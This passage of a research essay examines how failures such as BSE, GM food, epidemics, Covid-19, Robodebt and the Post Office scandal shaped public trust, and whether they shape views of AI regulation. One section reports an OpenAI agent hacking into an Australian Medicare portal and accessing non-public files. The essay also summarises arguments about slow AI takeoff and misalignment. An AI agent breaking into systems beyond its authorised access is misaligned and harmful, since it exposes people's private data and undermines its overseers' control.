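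The government maintained that people could not catch BSE from meat. In 1990 the disease turned up in a cat, which showed that it could jump between species. Beef consumption fell, then recovered in the early 1990s. In 1995, a television documentary reported that a 19-year-old had died of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease. The government chose not to investigate the death and kept repeating that there was no evidence BSE could cause CJD.

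On March 20, 1996, the British government announced that scientists had found a new variant of CJD in ten young people and could not rule out a link with infected beef. Beef consumption fell by 40%. Powell and Leiss, whom James and Marks quote, wrote in 1997 that the announcement "shattered any remnants of credibility enjoyed by the British government". That may have been true at the time, but a year was too soon to know whether the damage would last.

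The dispute over GM food followed almost at once. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. His institute suspended him and banned him from talking to the media for almost four months. Leading plant scientists criticised his findings. In 1999 a laboratory study suggested that pollen from GM maize could harm monarch butterflies, but later field studies did not confirm the risk. In May 2000 the agriculture ministry admitted that up to 600 farms had accidentally sown GM oilseed rape that was not approved for sale in Europe. The contaminated seed was a clear failure of regulation, whereas the other two episodes were disputes about research.

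James and Marks used the Eurobarometer, a European Commission survey, to track British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies that develop or control biotechnology. Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, when negative coverage peaked, and then rose to 50% in 2002. Confidence in each of the three kinds of institution followed the same pattern.

The rise was nearly three times as large as the fall. Trust can rise this much even if Slovic is right that it is slow to return, because the trend depends on how many good and bad events occur as well as on how strongly people react to each one. If a bad event lowers trust in an institution by 3 points and a good one raises it by 1, trust will rise whenever there are more than three good events for each bad one. After 1999 the British press wrote less about GM food, and its coverage was more positive.

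The Eurobarometer figures also can't show how much trust BSE destroyed, because they start in the year of the announcement and concern biotechnology rather than beef. People could have regained confidence in university geneticists and still disbelieved what the agriculture ministry told them about beef.

James and Marks found that trust depended significantly on how much science people knew, and they suggest that this knowledge softens the effect of bad news. That might explain why some people regained trust sooner than others. It explains the national rise less convincingly, because the British public's knowledge of science is unlikely to have grown enough in three years.

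Knowledge can also make people less trusting. In *Social Divisions of Trust*, Taylor-Gooby describes sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land was contaminated by radiation from the Chernobyl accident. Government scientists wrongly predicted how the contamination would develop, which cost the farmers a great deal of money. The scientists also made elementary mistakes about sheep and local conditions that the farmers could see. The farmers became thoroughly sceptical of whatever the scientists said.

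But scepticism doesn't always mean distrust. Taylor-Gooby studied British opinion around the time of *GM Nation?*, a large public consultation on GM crops in 2002–3. Among better-off people, those who were more sceptical trusted institutions less, but among working-class and less educated people, scepticism and trust tended to go together. The number of people who start questioning officials after a policy failure may therefore be a poor measure of how many have stopped trusting them.

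### Does trust come before acceptance?

The British may have rejected GM food because BSE had made them distrust regulators. This explanation assumes that trust affects what people think of a technology, but the influence could run the other way. People may dislike GM food because it seems unnatural, and then think badly of whoever approves it.

The two explanations imply different correlations. Suppose, to take invented figures, that acceptance of GM food correlates at 0.6 with trust in its regulators and at −0.7 with perceived risk. If trust increases acceptance only by making the food seem less risky, then

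trust–acceptance correlation = trust–risk correlation × risk–acceptance correlation

0.6 = trust–risk correlation × −0.7

so trust and perceived risk should correlate at about −0.86. If instead both are expressions of a general attitude to GM food, which acceptance measures, they should correlate at only 0.6 × −0.7 = −0.42.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, used three sets of British data on GM food to test whether trust in regulators affects how acceptable people find the food or reflects it. They concluded that trust reflects acceptability. How good or bad people felt about GM food in general explained much of the correlation among trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptability.

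However, correlations cannot settle the question. In the invented example, the figure of −0.42 would also appear if trust shaped people's general attitude and that attitude then shaped how risky the food seemed. The data would count against one way trust could lead to acceptance, but not all of them.

Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, tested the effect of trust in an experiment on 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (Scholderer, 2004) gives the details. In the summer of 1999, researchers approached people in shopping malls and asked what they thought of gene technology in food production. They gave some people a four-page brochure with the arguments for and against, others a one-page leaflet about a GM beer or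 yoghurt, and a control group no information.

The researchers also randomly named an invented industry association, an invented consumer association or the European Commission as the leaflet's source. The information had little effect on attitudes, and what people thought of the source added very little. If trust drove attitudes, the same leaflet should have been more persuasive when it seemed to come from a more trusted organisation.

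People's earlier attitudes to GM food predicted how much they trusted the source. The table shows how much of the variation in their ratings of the organisation came from these attitudes, and how much from which organisation the researchers had named.

| | Denmark | Germany | Italy | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of expertise: earlier attitude | 8% | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| Rating of expertise: organisation named | 2% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
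| Rating of trustworthiness: earlier attitude | 8% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Rating of trustworthiness: organisation named | 2% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

Frewer and colleagues concluded that attitudes drove trust. The Danish figures fit that conclusion well, but in Italy the choice of organisation mattered at least as much as the earlier attitude. Both factors explained only a small share of the variation in trust.

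The researchers randomly assigned organisations but not shoppers' attitudes, and some shoppers may have disliked GM food in the first place because they distrusted the people behind it. The researchers also excluded anyone who gave gene technology the lowest possible rating on all three opening questions, so the results do not cover its firmest opponents. A leaflet from an unfamiliar association is also a weak test of trust compared with ten years of official statements about beef.

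Trust and attitudes may well affect each other. Kelley (2014), in *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion*, analysed five Australian surveys of 8,730 people between 1994 and 2002 with a model that allowed influence in both directions. Trust in scientists made people more favourable to GM products, and people who already favoured the products were more inclined to trust the scientists. Kelley warns that ordinary regressions, which assume that influence runs one way, can be seriously misleading. To separate the two directions, his own model must assume that some things affect trust without directly affecting attitudes, or the reverse.

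By 2016, trust in institutions had only a minor influence on British acceptance of GM food. *Why rational argument fails the genetic modification (GM) debate* (Mallinson, Russell et al., 2018) reports a survey of 3,116 adults, 55% of whom were open to GM food. The strongest predictors of opposition were emotional dislike of GM food and a belief in the sanctity of food. However, the regression used to estimate the influence of trust held emotional dislike fixed. If distrust of the government caused some of that dislike, the estimate left out part of the effect of distrust.

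The BSE beef crisis clearly damaged officials' credibility, but it is unclear whether it caused British opposition to GM food. If people's trust in GM regulators mostly reflected what they thought of the food, a better regulator would not have persuaded many of them to eat it.

### Growing up with an epidemic

The best evidence on how long a loss of trust can last comes from research on epidemics before Covid-19. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka, 2020) combines Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries, carried out between 2006 and 2018, with a database of epidemics since 1970. It looks at which epidemics each person lived through between the ages of 18 and 25, because psychologists have long argued that people form lasting political attitudes in those years.

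They took a similar approach to trust in scientists. Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka (2021), in *Revenge of the experts*, used a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries and estimated an equation of this form:

trust = b₁ × personal characteristics + b₂ × exposure at 18–25 + country effect + age effect + country's age trend + error

Exposure is the share of the country's population affected by epidemics, averaged over the eight years when the person was 18 to 25. If an epidemic hit a country in 1990, someone born in 1970 counts as exposed because they were 20, while someone born in 1950 does not because they were 40. The equation accounts for differences in trust between countries and between age groups, so b₂ measures how much less exposed people trust than expected for their country and age.

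The table compares people who had the highest exposure with people who had none.

| | Average in the survey | Difference with the highest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the national government | 50% | −5.1 points |
| Confidence in the honesty of elections | 51% | −7.2 points |
| Approval of the country's leader | 50% | −6.2 points |
| Trust in scientists | 76% | −11 points |

The political losses fade gradually and last at least two decades. King's College London's *epidemics have damaging effect on trust in political process* gives the same three figures for these losses in the version the economists published in 2024.

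Few people had close to the highest exposure. Because the equation is linear, someone with a tenth of that exposure would be only about half a point less likely to have confidence in the government. The countries with the most epidemics in the science study were mainly in Africa, led by Niger and Nigeria with 25 each, while rich countries had five or fewer. Covid-19 affected rich countries far more than earlier epidemics had, and their citizens may not react in the same way.

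The method also misses any loss of trust that all age groups share. If an epidemic lowered everyone's trust by 10 points, the country effect would absorb the fall and b₂ would be zero. The economists' results are therefore good evidence that young adults lose more trust than older people, but they don't rule out a smaller loss among older people.

People seem to have lost trust in those responsible for handling the epidemic rather than in everyone. Exposure to epidemics did not change trust in doctors and nurses, or opinions of science as an activity. It reduced trust in scientists mainly among people with little scientific education, who may have taken ordinary disagreements between researchers as a sign of bias or dishonesty. Diseases that don't spread from person to person, for which a quick government response matters less, had no similar effect on political trust.

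Economic hardship may be another reason the loss of trust lasts. The published version of *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy, 2024) links this loss to lower income and unemployment later in life. Someone who left school during an epidemic and never found a good job has a reason to distrust the government that depends little on remembering the epidemic. But the 2020 version controlled for people's income and employment at the time of the survey and still found less trust, so hardship is probably not the whole explanation.

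### Trust since Covid-19

Trust in government rose at first, but the increase did not last. Eichengreen and colleagues cite a survey of 15 European countries in which lockdowns were associated with a 2% increase in trust in the short term. Trust often rises in a crisis. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Americans' trust in their government reached levels not seen since the mid-1960s, according to research that Aksoy and colleagues cite.

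Trust in scientists also held up at first. In the United States, overall trust in science was the same in March 2020 as in December 2019, although it rose slightly among conservatives and fell slightly among liberals. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest later fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. A year later it was 76%, a recovery of about a fifth of the loss.

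Americans' general trust in their government shows hardly any lasting effect of the pandemic. Because this trust depends heavily on which party holds the presidency, the fairest comparison is between surveys taken under the same president. With Donald Trump in office both times, trust was only 2 points lower among Republicans and 3 points lower among Democrats in September 2025 than in August 2020. This comparison misses any change during the first five months of the pandemic, but the later disputes over vaccines and school closures don't seem to have changed trust much.

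These figures are consistent with the research on earlier epidemics, because a loss of trust among young adults would barely change a national average. People who were 18 to 25 in 2020 make up roughly an eighth of American adults. If they became 5 points less likely to trust the government and nobody else changed, the national figure would fall by about 0.6 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. To detect the loss, pollsters would have to compare people by year of birth. If the earlier pattern holds, the difference should still be visible in 2040.

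Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret, because trust also affects how well a country copes with a disease. Aksoy and colleagues cite the argument that Nordic countries contained Covid-19 better than Italy partly because their citizens trusted the government more. If that is right, a country with low trust after the pandemic may have had low trust before it, and fared worse because of it.

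Losing trust in politicians can also make people want a different kind of government rather than less of it. After the outbreak in Spain, researchers found a stronger preference there for rule by experts and for strong leaders.

### What makes a failure last

Young adults may react more strongly because they have fewer settled opinions. Aksoy and colleagues mention, as one explanation, that people's views harden as they meet information that confirms them. This fits the British survey on GM food, in which people with firm opinions interpreted events to suit those opinions and the undecided reacted more to bad news. When a policy fails, a 20-year-old is more likely than a 50-year-old to be undecided about the government, and has more years left to remember the failure.

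The quality of the government's response also seems to matter. Aksoy and colleagues found that epidemics damaged trust more, and for longer, when the government at the time was weak. Weak governments also took longer to act against Covid-19 after their first confirmed case, which suggests that people lost trust because responses were slow or ineffective. But the researchers did not measure how well governments had handled the earlier epidemics, and weak governments may disappoint their citizens in many other ways. Better evidence that a good response helps comes from West Africa, where exposure to Ebola increased trust in government, especially where the authorities responded robustly.

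The damage to trust was limited to democracies. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that people there expect the government to respond to their needs, while people under autocratic rule expect less and so are less disappointed. Democracies may also find it harder to keep officials from contradicting each other in public. Another possibility, which Aksoy and colleagues don't discuss, is that some people in autocracies lose trust but are afraid to tell an interviewer.

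Distrust can make the next failure more likely. During an Ebola epidemic in Liberia, people with little trust in the government were less likely to take precautions at home or follow its social distancing rules. Eichengreen and colleagues found that people exposed to epidemics as young adults were less likely to have their children vaccinated. If enough children go unvaccinated, a disease can return, make the government look incompetent again, and lead another generation to distrust it.

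Concealment should damage trust more than an honest mistake, because it gives people two reasons for distrust. James and Marks distinguish between honour, meaning someone would not exploit our trust on purpose, and competence, meaning they would not do so by accident. If British officials had said in 1990 that they did not know whether BSE could infect people, the events of 1996 would have counted mainly against their competence. Because they kept insisting that beef was safe, people could also conclude that they had lied. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, list honesty, knowledge and similarity to oneself among the qualities that lead people to trust someone.

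It is uncertain how much longer a failure lowers trust when officials conceal it. The students in Slovic's experiment thought a cover-up would greatly reduce their trust, but the experiment did not measure how long the effect would last. To measure the difference, researchers would have to track trust for years after two similar failures, one that officials hid and one they admitted immediately.

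Some evidence suggests that accountability helps institutions keep trust. In Slovic's experiment, the only good news that had much effect was that local citizens and environmentalists had joined a board with legal power to close the plant. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's 2004 survey, important conditions for trusting the regulation of GM food included making companies liable for damage, consulting the public, labelling GM products and providing a test to detect them. All of these measures give people some protection even if they were wrong to trust the regulator.

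It is less clear that holding someone to account after a failure restores trust. In 2000, Britain gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, separate from the agriculture ministry that had handled BSE. Confidence in the bodies responsible for biotechnology rose by 16 points between 1999 and 2002, which is consistent with the change having helped. But confidence also rose in universities and industry, which the new agency had not replaced.

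## Do earlier policy failures carry over to views of AI?

No study seems to have directly tested whether living through a policy failure changes people's views of AI or its regulation. The closest evidence comes from failures of automated government, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, and from experiments in which people read about such failures. In an American experiment, people who read that a government's algorithm was biased thought clearly worse of it. But Australians trust their public services slightly more now than they did while Robodebt was running, and they are more confident about their government's use of AI than the average for rich democracies.

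### Covid-19, trade and social media

No published study seems to link people's opinions of the Covid-19 response to their opinions of AI. A simple correlation would be hard to interpret, because Americans' views of both differ by party. People also drew opposite lessons from the pandemic. Someone who thinks the government closed schools for too long might want it to leave AI alone, while someone who thinks it acted too late might want strict rules early. If the two groups were about equally large, a survey could find no relation even though the pandemic had affected nearly everyone's opinion. Researchers would therefore have to ask whether the government did too much or too little, as well as whether it did well.

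Research on trade addresses this question a little more directly. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people to test whether AI might provoke a backlash like the one against globalisation. Both may create jobs and lower prices, but they can also put people out of work. The results suggest that support depends on prices as well as jobs. Magistro and colleagues also found signs of a divide between the American parties.

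People may judge AI and trade by similar standards, but that doesn't show that a bad experience with trade turns them against AI. A steelworker who lost his job to imports and a colleague who kept his might weigh prices against jobs in the same way. To test for that effect, researchers would have to compare views of AI between workers like these, or between towns that lost many factories and similar towns that did not.

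Social media is a more obvious precedent, since Google and Meta are important in both industries. Yet no study seems to have tested whether people who think governments regulated social media too weakly want stricter rules for AI. The closest figures come from Australia, where 4% of people trust AI companies and 3% trust social media companies, according to Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (2026). People may expect AI companies to behave as social media companies did. But trust also fell in insurance, telecommunications, retail and real estate, so Australians may distrust any business that holds a lot of their data.

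### Robodebt

From 2016, the Australian government used a computer system to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people on welfare, many of whom owed nothing. Centrelink, the agency that pays most benefits, had long compared the income people reported with their tax records. It found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of them. The new system needed far less human work and, at its peak, sent 20,000 debt notices a week.

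The system wrongly divided each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, because tax records showed income for a whole year but Centrelink works out benefits by the fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 over the year, which the system treats as A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits stop at a fortnightly income of A$900, the system will claim back all A$6,500 she received, although she was entitled to all of it. The notices did not explain the calculation, and recipients had to prove it wrong themselves, which could require payslips they no longer had.

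The Australian Greens, who opposed the scheme, say on their *Robodebt* page that it claimed A$1.7 billion in debts from 453,000 people. The page also cites the official inquiry's conclusion that the scheme cost the government A$565 million after refunds and other expenses. Some families blamed the debt notices for suicides.

Ministers defended Robodebt until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that averaging income in this way was unlawful. It scrapped the scheme in May 2020 and later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. After the opposition won the 2022 election, it set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which made 57 recommendations. One was for a body to monitor automated decisions by government agencies, as iTnews reported in *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Australian Government presented its response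 as part of a wider effort to build trust in government.

The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt* argues that vulnerable people came to fear the welfare agencies that should have supported them. This is plausible, but national surveys show almost no sign of it. The first three figures below come from Grattan's *Australians became more satisfied with federal public services* (2020), and the last two from the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025).

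| Survey | Trust federal public services | State of Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 59% | Still running |
| February 2020 | 57% | Government had conceded that averaging was unlawful |
| June 2020 | 65% | Government had just scrapped it |
| 2023–24 | 58% | Royal commission had just reported |
| 2024–25 | 62% | Over for about five years |

Trust was about the same in the year after the royal commission's damning report as before the pandemic. The jump in mid-2020 probably had more to do with Covid-19 than with the end of Robodebt, because trust in other institutions and leaders rose at the same time. The 2025 report gives the pandemic peak as 62% rather than 65%, so the older and newer figures may not be exactly comparable.

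Centrelink was the least trusted of 17 services in the 2023 survey, at 63%, according to YourLifeChoices' *Public service departments you trust the most*. But it serves people who are short of money and often waiting for a decision, so it would probably have been less popular than the passport office anyway. By 2025, trust in Centrelink, satisfaction with it, or both had risen by more than five points in a year. When the Australian Public Service Commission asked people why their trust in public services had changed, those whose trust had risen mostly mentioned things like shorter waits and better websites. Those whose trust had fallen often described bad service, such as a three-month wait for a payment.

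However, a national average is a poor way to look for the damage, because the 453,000 people in the scheme are only a little over 2% of Australian adults. If each of them became 30 percentage points less likely to trust public services, and nobody else changed, the national figure would fall by only about 0.7 points. It would be better to ask respondents whether they ever received a Robodebt notice. About 330 of the 15,000 people surveyed in a year should say yes, which is enough to compare their views of AI with those of other people on benefits.

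### The Netherlands and Britain

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) attributes this to an algorithm that disproportionately picked out families with dual nationality or a migrant background. Officials then demanded that parents repay their benefits, which ruined many families. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but his party came first in the election two months later.

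Britain's Post Office scandal involved older and simpler software, an accounting system called Horizon whose faults made money appear to be missing from local branches. The Post Office insisted the system was reliable and prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, for theft or false accounting. In 2024, after a television drama made the case famous, Parliament passed a law to overturn the convictions.

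No survey seems to isolate the effect of either scandal on opinions of AI, so the best available evidence is a comparison of countries. In 2025, the OECD asked people whether they were confident that government agencies would achieve six things when using AI, such as better-tailored services, lower costs and fair treatment. On average, 35% were not confident of any of the six. The share was over 40% in the United Kingdom, where the Horizon scandal took place, but also in Norway, Iceland and Estonia, which had no comparable scandal.

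Australia doesn't fit the idea of a lasting effect either. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* reports that Australians were more confident than the OECD average on all six points, and that trust in government rose from 38% in 2021 to 51% in 2025. The department has an interest in announcing good news, but the figures come from the OECD's survey. They don't rule out harm from Robodebt, since Australians might have been even more confident without it. The 2025 figures also follow a change of government in 2022, when a party that had campaigned against Robodebt came to power.

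The effect may also be weak because people don't think of these scandals as failures of AI. Someone angry about the Post Office scandal could see no connection with ChatGPT. The Post Office's Horizon system was faulty accounting software, and Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26. The OECD calls only the Dutch system AI.

### Governments as users and as regulators

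In all three scandals, governments or public bodies failed as users of a computer system rather than as regulators of a company's system. Such failures could raise or lower support for regulation. Carl, the invented neighbour who supports a rule only if he thinks it has a good enough chance of working, might conclude from Robodebt that officials who can't check their own calculations can't supervise an AI company. But he would also have a new reason to want rules that restrain the government.

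*How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a consultation in which almost a quarter of respondents wanted to limit the use of AI until guardrails were in place and people understood the risks. One woman wanted "No public services until governance frameworks are established". She evidently doubted the government as a user of AI, but she still expected somebody, presumably the same government, to write the rules. People who answer a government consultation are not typical of the public, so we can't infer much about public opinion from the share who held this view.

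People's doubts about government use of AI are mostly about how they will be treated. In the OECD's survey, 43% were confident that AI would give them better-tailored services and 42% that it would cut costs, but only 35% expected fair treatment, 34% expected agencies to be open about where they use AI, and 32% expected their personal information to be safe. Robodebt both treated people unfairly and lost money.

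People who are confident in the government as a regulator of technology are usually also confident in it as a user of AI. In an OECD regression predicting how many of the six things each person was confident about, by far the best predictor was whether the person expected the government to regulate new technologies appropriately. Trust in the national government also mattered, but less. One explanation is that people who see a competent regulator feel safer when the government itself uses AI. Another is that the two questions measure much the same thing, because both ask whether the government will handle technology well. The regression can't show which explanation is right, or whether a failure in the government's own use of AI would lower confidence in it as a regulator.

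The OECD's *Government at a Glance 2025* reports that less than half of people think their government can regulate new technologies appropriately. The OECD could learn more by publishing these answers alongside the same people's answers about whether their government will use AI well. If many people expect their government to do one well but not the other, the two opinions are separate enough that a policy failure could damage only one of them.

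In early 2026, people in Australia still looked to the government for protection from AI (Minderoo Foundation, 2026). Australia's privacy regulator, OAIC, reports that 72% expect government agencies to use AI responsibly, a higher share than for health services. This may not reflect trust, because "expect" can mean that people think agencies will behave responsibly or that they think agencies should.

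### Reading about a failure

*Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, 2021) reports a June 2019 experiment with 1,460 American adults on how reading about a failure changes opinion. Half read about a local health department that used an algorithm to predict which children were at risk of abuse, and the other half about a court that used one to predict which detainees would fail to appear for trial.

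Some people in each half read nothing more, while the rest also read about one of three problems: the algorithm was biased, officials could not see how it reached its recommendations, or it reduced human contact. Everyone then rated the government's use of the algorithm on scales from −10 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average ratings were among people who read about a problem than among those who did not.

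| Problem described | Feelings about the use of the algorithm | Trust in its decisions | Effect on quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human contact | −0.78 | −0.41* | −0.73* |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect of bias is about a third of a standard deviation, which means the average person who read about bias felt worse about the algorithm than roughly 63% of those who read about no problem. Schiff and colleagues conclude that people care most about fairness, then transparency, then human contact. The order is the same in all three columns, but the gap between bias and lack of transparency could be due to chance.

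Reactions were similar whether the cases involved children or detainees. Conservatives initially liked the algorithms more than liberals did, but the problems lowered both groups' ratings by about the same amount. If that holds more widely, a scandal like Robodebt should not divide people by ideology the way a change of president does. However, the invented scandals, unlike real ones, had no politicians to blame. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose users tend to be younger and more liberal than the public.

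A more basic limit is that the experiment doesn't test for a carry-over, because people rated the same algorithm they had just read about. If someone avoids a restaurant after hearing that it gave people food poisoning, we don't learn whether they will avoid other restaurants. The "trust" in the table is also trust in the algorithm's decisions, not in the government. To test for a carry-over, researchers could have people read about Robodebt and then ask them about something else, such as safety testing for OpenAI's models.

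Good news about safeguards seems to have much less effect. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, describes two Belgian experiments that tested whether a government can persuade people that its AI project is trustworthy. One experiment had 12 groups and the other had 8, and different groups read about different safeguards, such as legal compliance, limits on data collection, a human who makes the final decision, and protection against discrimination. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that, in the study published in 2023, such information hardly changed people's trust.

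Together, the two studies are not a fair test of the asymmetry principle, which predicts that bad news about government AI matters more than good news. The Americans read about a definite fault in one system, while the Belgians read fairly general assurances, and general statements are easy to ignore whether they are good or bad. A fair test would describe a specific success, such as an audit that looked for bias and found none.

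The Belgian result implies that if a past failure made people distrust their government, a leaflet about ethical AI is unlikely to remove that distrust. A failure could therefore affect views of AI indirectly, by first lowering trust in government.

This indirect effect would probably be small, and ordinary polls could easily miss it. Suppose a scandal lowered trust in government by a third of a standard deviation, about as much as bias lowered ratings of the algorithm. In Bullock and colleagues' American survey, trust in government had a correlation of 0.39 with trust in AI systems. Even if the whole correlation came from the effect of trust in government, trust in AI systems would fall by about 0.13 standard deviations. Researchers would need around 930 people affected by the scandal, and as many who weren't, for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Support for slowing AI down would fall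 by only 0.03 standard deviations, based on the coefficient of 0.09 for the single question on trust in government. The same chance of detecting that drop would require more than 17,000 people in each group.

### The Medicare breach

A new case in Australia involves frontier AI itself. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, and Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later revealed delays and worries inside the government as well.

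Nobody seems to have measured the breach's effect on trust yet. The breach happened in June 2026, but the public did not hear about it until late September, so it cannot have caused the falls that the Australian Public Service Commission (2026) found in June. Trust fell that month in every institution the commission asked about, and satisfaction with democracy was 7.6 points lower than in March. The commission planned its next survey for September, and people interviewed before the news broke would not have known about the breach either.

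Australians' opinion of AI was already getting worse. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that 64% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. If the figure is higher in a 2027 poll, that trend may explain some of the rise.

The breach also differs from Robodebt because a company's system did the damage and the government was the victim. Australians might blame OpenAI and want stricter rules, or they might blame the government for leaving the portal open to attack and doubt that it could enforce such rules. A survey that measured only trust in AI would not separate these reactions. Researchers would need to measure confidence in the company, in the government's care of personal data and in its ability to regulate AI, and compare people who had heard of the breach with similar people who had not.

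## What do writers on AI conclude from past policy failures?

Writers on AI draw opposite conclusions from the same policy failures. Some think Covid-19 showed that governments act too late, while others think it showed that governments do too much and rarely admit it. Both groups argue from analogy, so their arguments depend on how closely regulating AI resembles fighting a virus, approving a medicine or licensing a reactor.

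### Acting too late

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked what the first months of the pandemic implied for a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy gradually. Under the definition she used, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. A slow takeoff would therefore still be extremely fast by normal standards, but governments would see a great deal of change before the most powerful systems arrived.

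Her argument has four premises:

1. If AI advances gradually, governments can learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem.
2. Covid-19 gave governments the same opportunities.
3. Most governments wasted them.
4. Unless institutions improve, they will waste them again with AI.

She concluded that we should not expect a slow takeoff to go well by default, and that it might not be much safer than a sudden one.

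Most of the post defends the third premise. Governments had experience with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to adapt its lessons to a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to buy protective equipment or prepare to test people. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to act before there was agreement risked looking hysterical, and Krakovna expected the same to happen to people who want early action on AI.

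She later added examples from the rest of the pandemic. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas. Britain and Canada banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. The possibility that the virus escaped from a laboratory had not led to any significant new effort to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. (In May 2025, Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the riskiest work of this kind, more than five years after the outbreak began.)

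She also noted, more hopefully, that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This suggests that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one. A few limited AI disasters might therefore prepare governments for a worse one.

### Is AI enough like a virus?

Krakovna's critics mostly disputed her comparison between the pandemic and AI rather than her account of the pandemic. One argued that AI would bring fewer surprises. He said the effects of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) would grow as systems became more powerful, but its causes should stay much the same, so researchers could study them in weaker systems. He withdrew part of this objection when another reader pointed out that governments had failed even at familiar tasks during the pandemic.

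His point about time is harder to answer. Most institutions took about two months to act against Covid-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if governments had several years to respond to AI. But he admitted that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes governments hurry.

He also argued that people can choose not to build a dangerous AI system but can't choose whether a new virus appears. Krakovna replied that governments can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. This only partly answers his argument, since no government can prevent every pandemic, but it shows that governments neglected prevention as well as treatment.

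Another critic thought the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared without warning, while AI will do a lot of visible work before it becomes dangerous. Other readers answered that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all been warnings. Krakovna doubted that visible progress would alarm people. If every home had a robot, she wrote, some people would take it as proof that AI was harmless, since their own robot had never tried to take over the world. She also said she was not very confident in the analogy and the pandemic had changed her estimate of the risk from AI only slightly.

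*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post by another writer, tried to draw lessons from the whole pandemic rather than its first months. It takes the outside view, predicting an outcome from how similar cases usually turn out rather than from the details of this one. Humanity usually muddles through a crisis, so the writer expects it to muddle through the arrival of powerful AI, without either extinction or a successful ban on AI. Once powerful AI exists, the writer argues, people will have to live with it, as they do with the virus. The writer also thinks safety researchers should accept partial solutions and everyone should expect misinformation once AI becomes a party issue.

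Krakovna and the later post's writer both have a low opinion of governments. Krakovna sees this as a reason to improve them, while the later post calls AI policy useless for controlling advanced AI unless governments become far more competent.

One reader objected that the advice to expect the median outcome is not reassuring if, say, advanced AI has a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the median outcome is then extinction. The outside view also relies on a record of crises that humanity survived, and the pandemic cannot fix this problem. That record could not include our own extinction, however likely one had been, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

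Events since 2020 have contradicted Krakovna on one point. She feared that people would not agree about AI until it was too late, but large majorities of Americans already support safety rules for it. Laws on frontier AI are in force in California and New York, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024.

The American government has been slower. In May 2026, Trump postponed an order on vetting AI models a few hours before he was due to sign it, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The order he signed in June was a weaker version that rules out compulsory licensing (Koonin, 2026, *Regulating AI Development*). Krakovna's argument is mainly about institutions that fail to see a danger, but here officials had seen it and written a plan that the president decided against.

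### Doing too much

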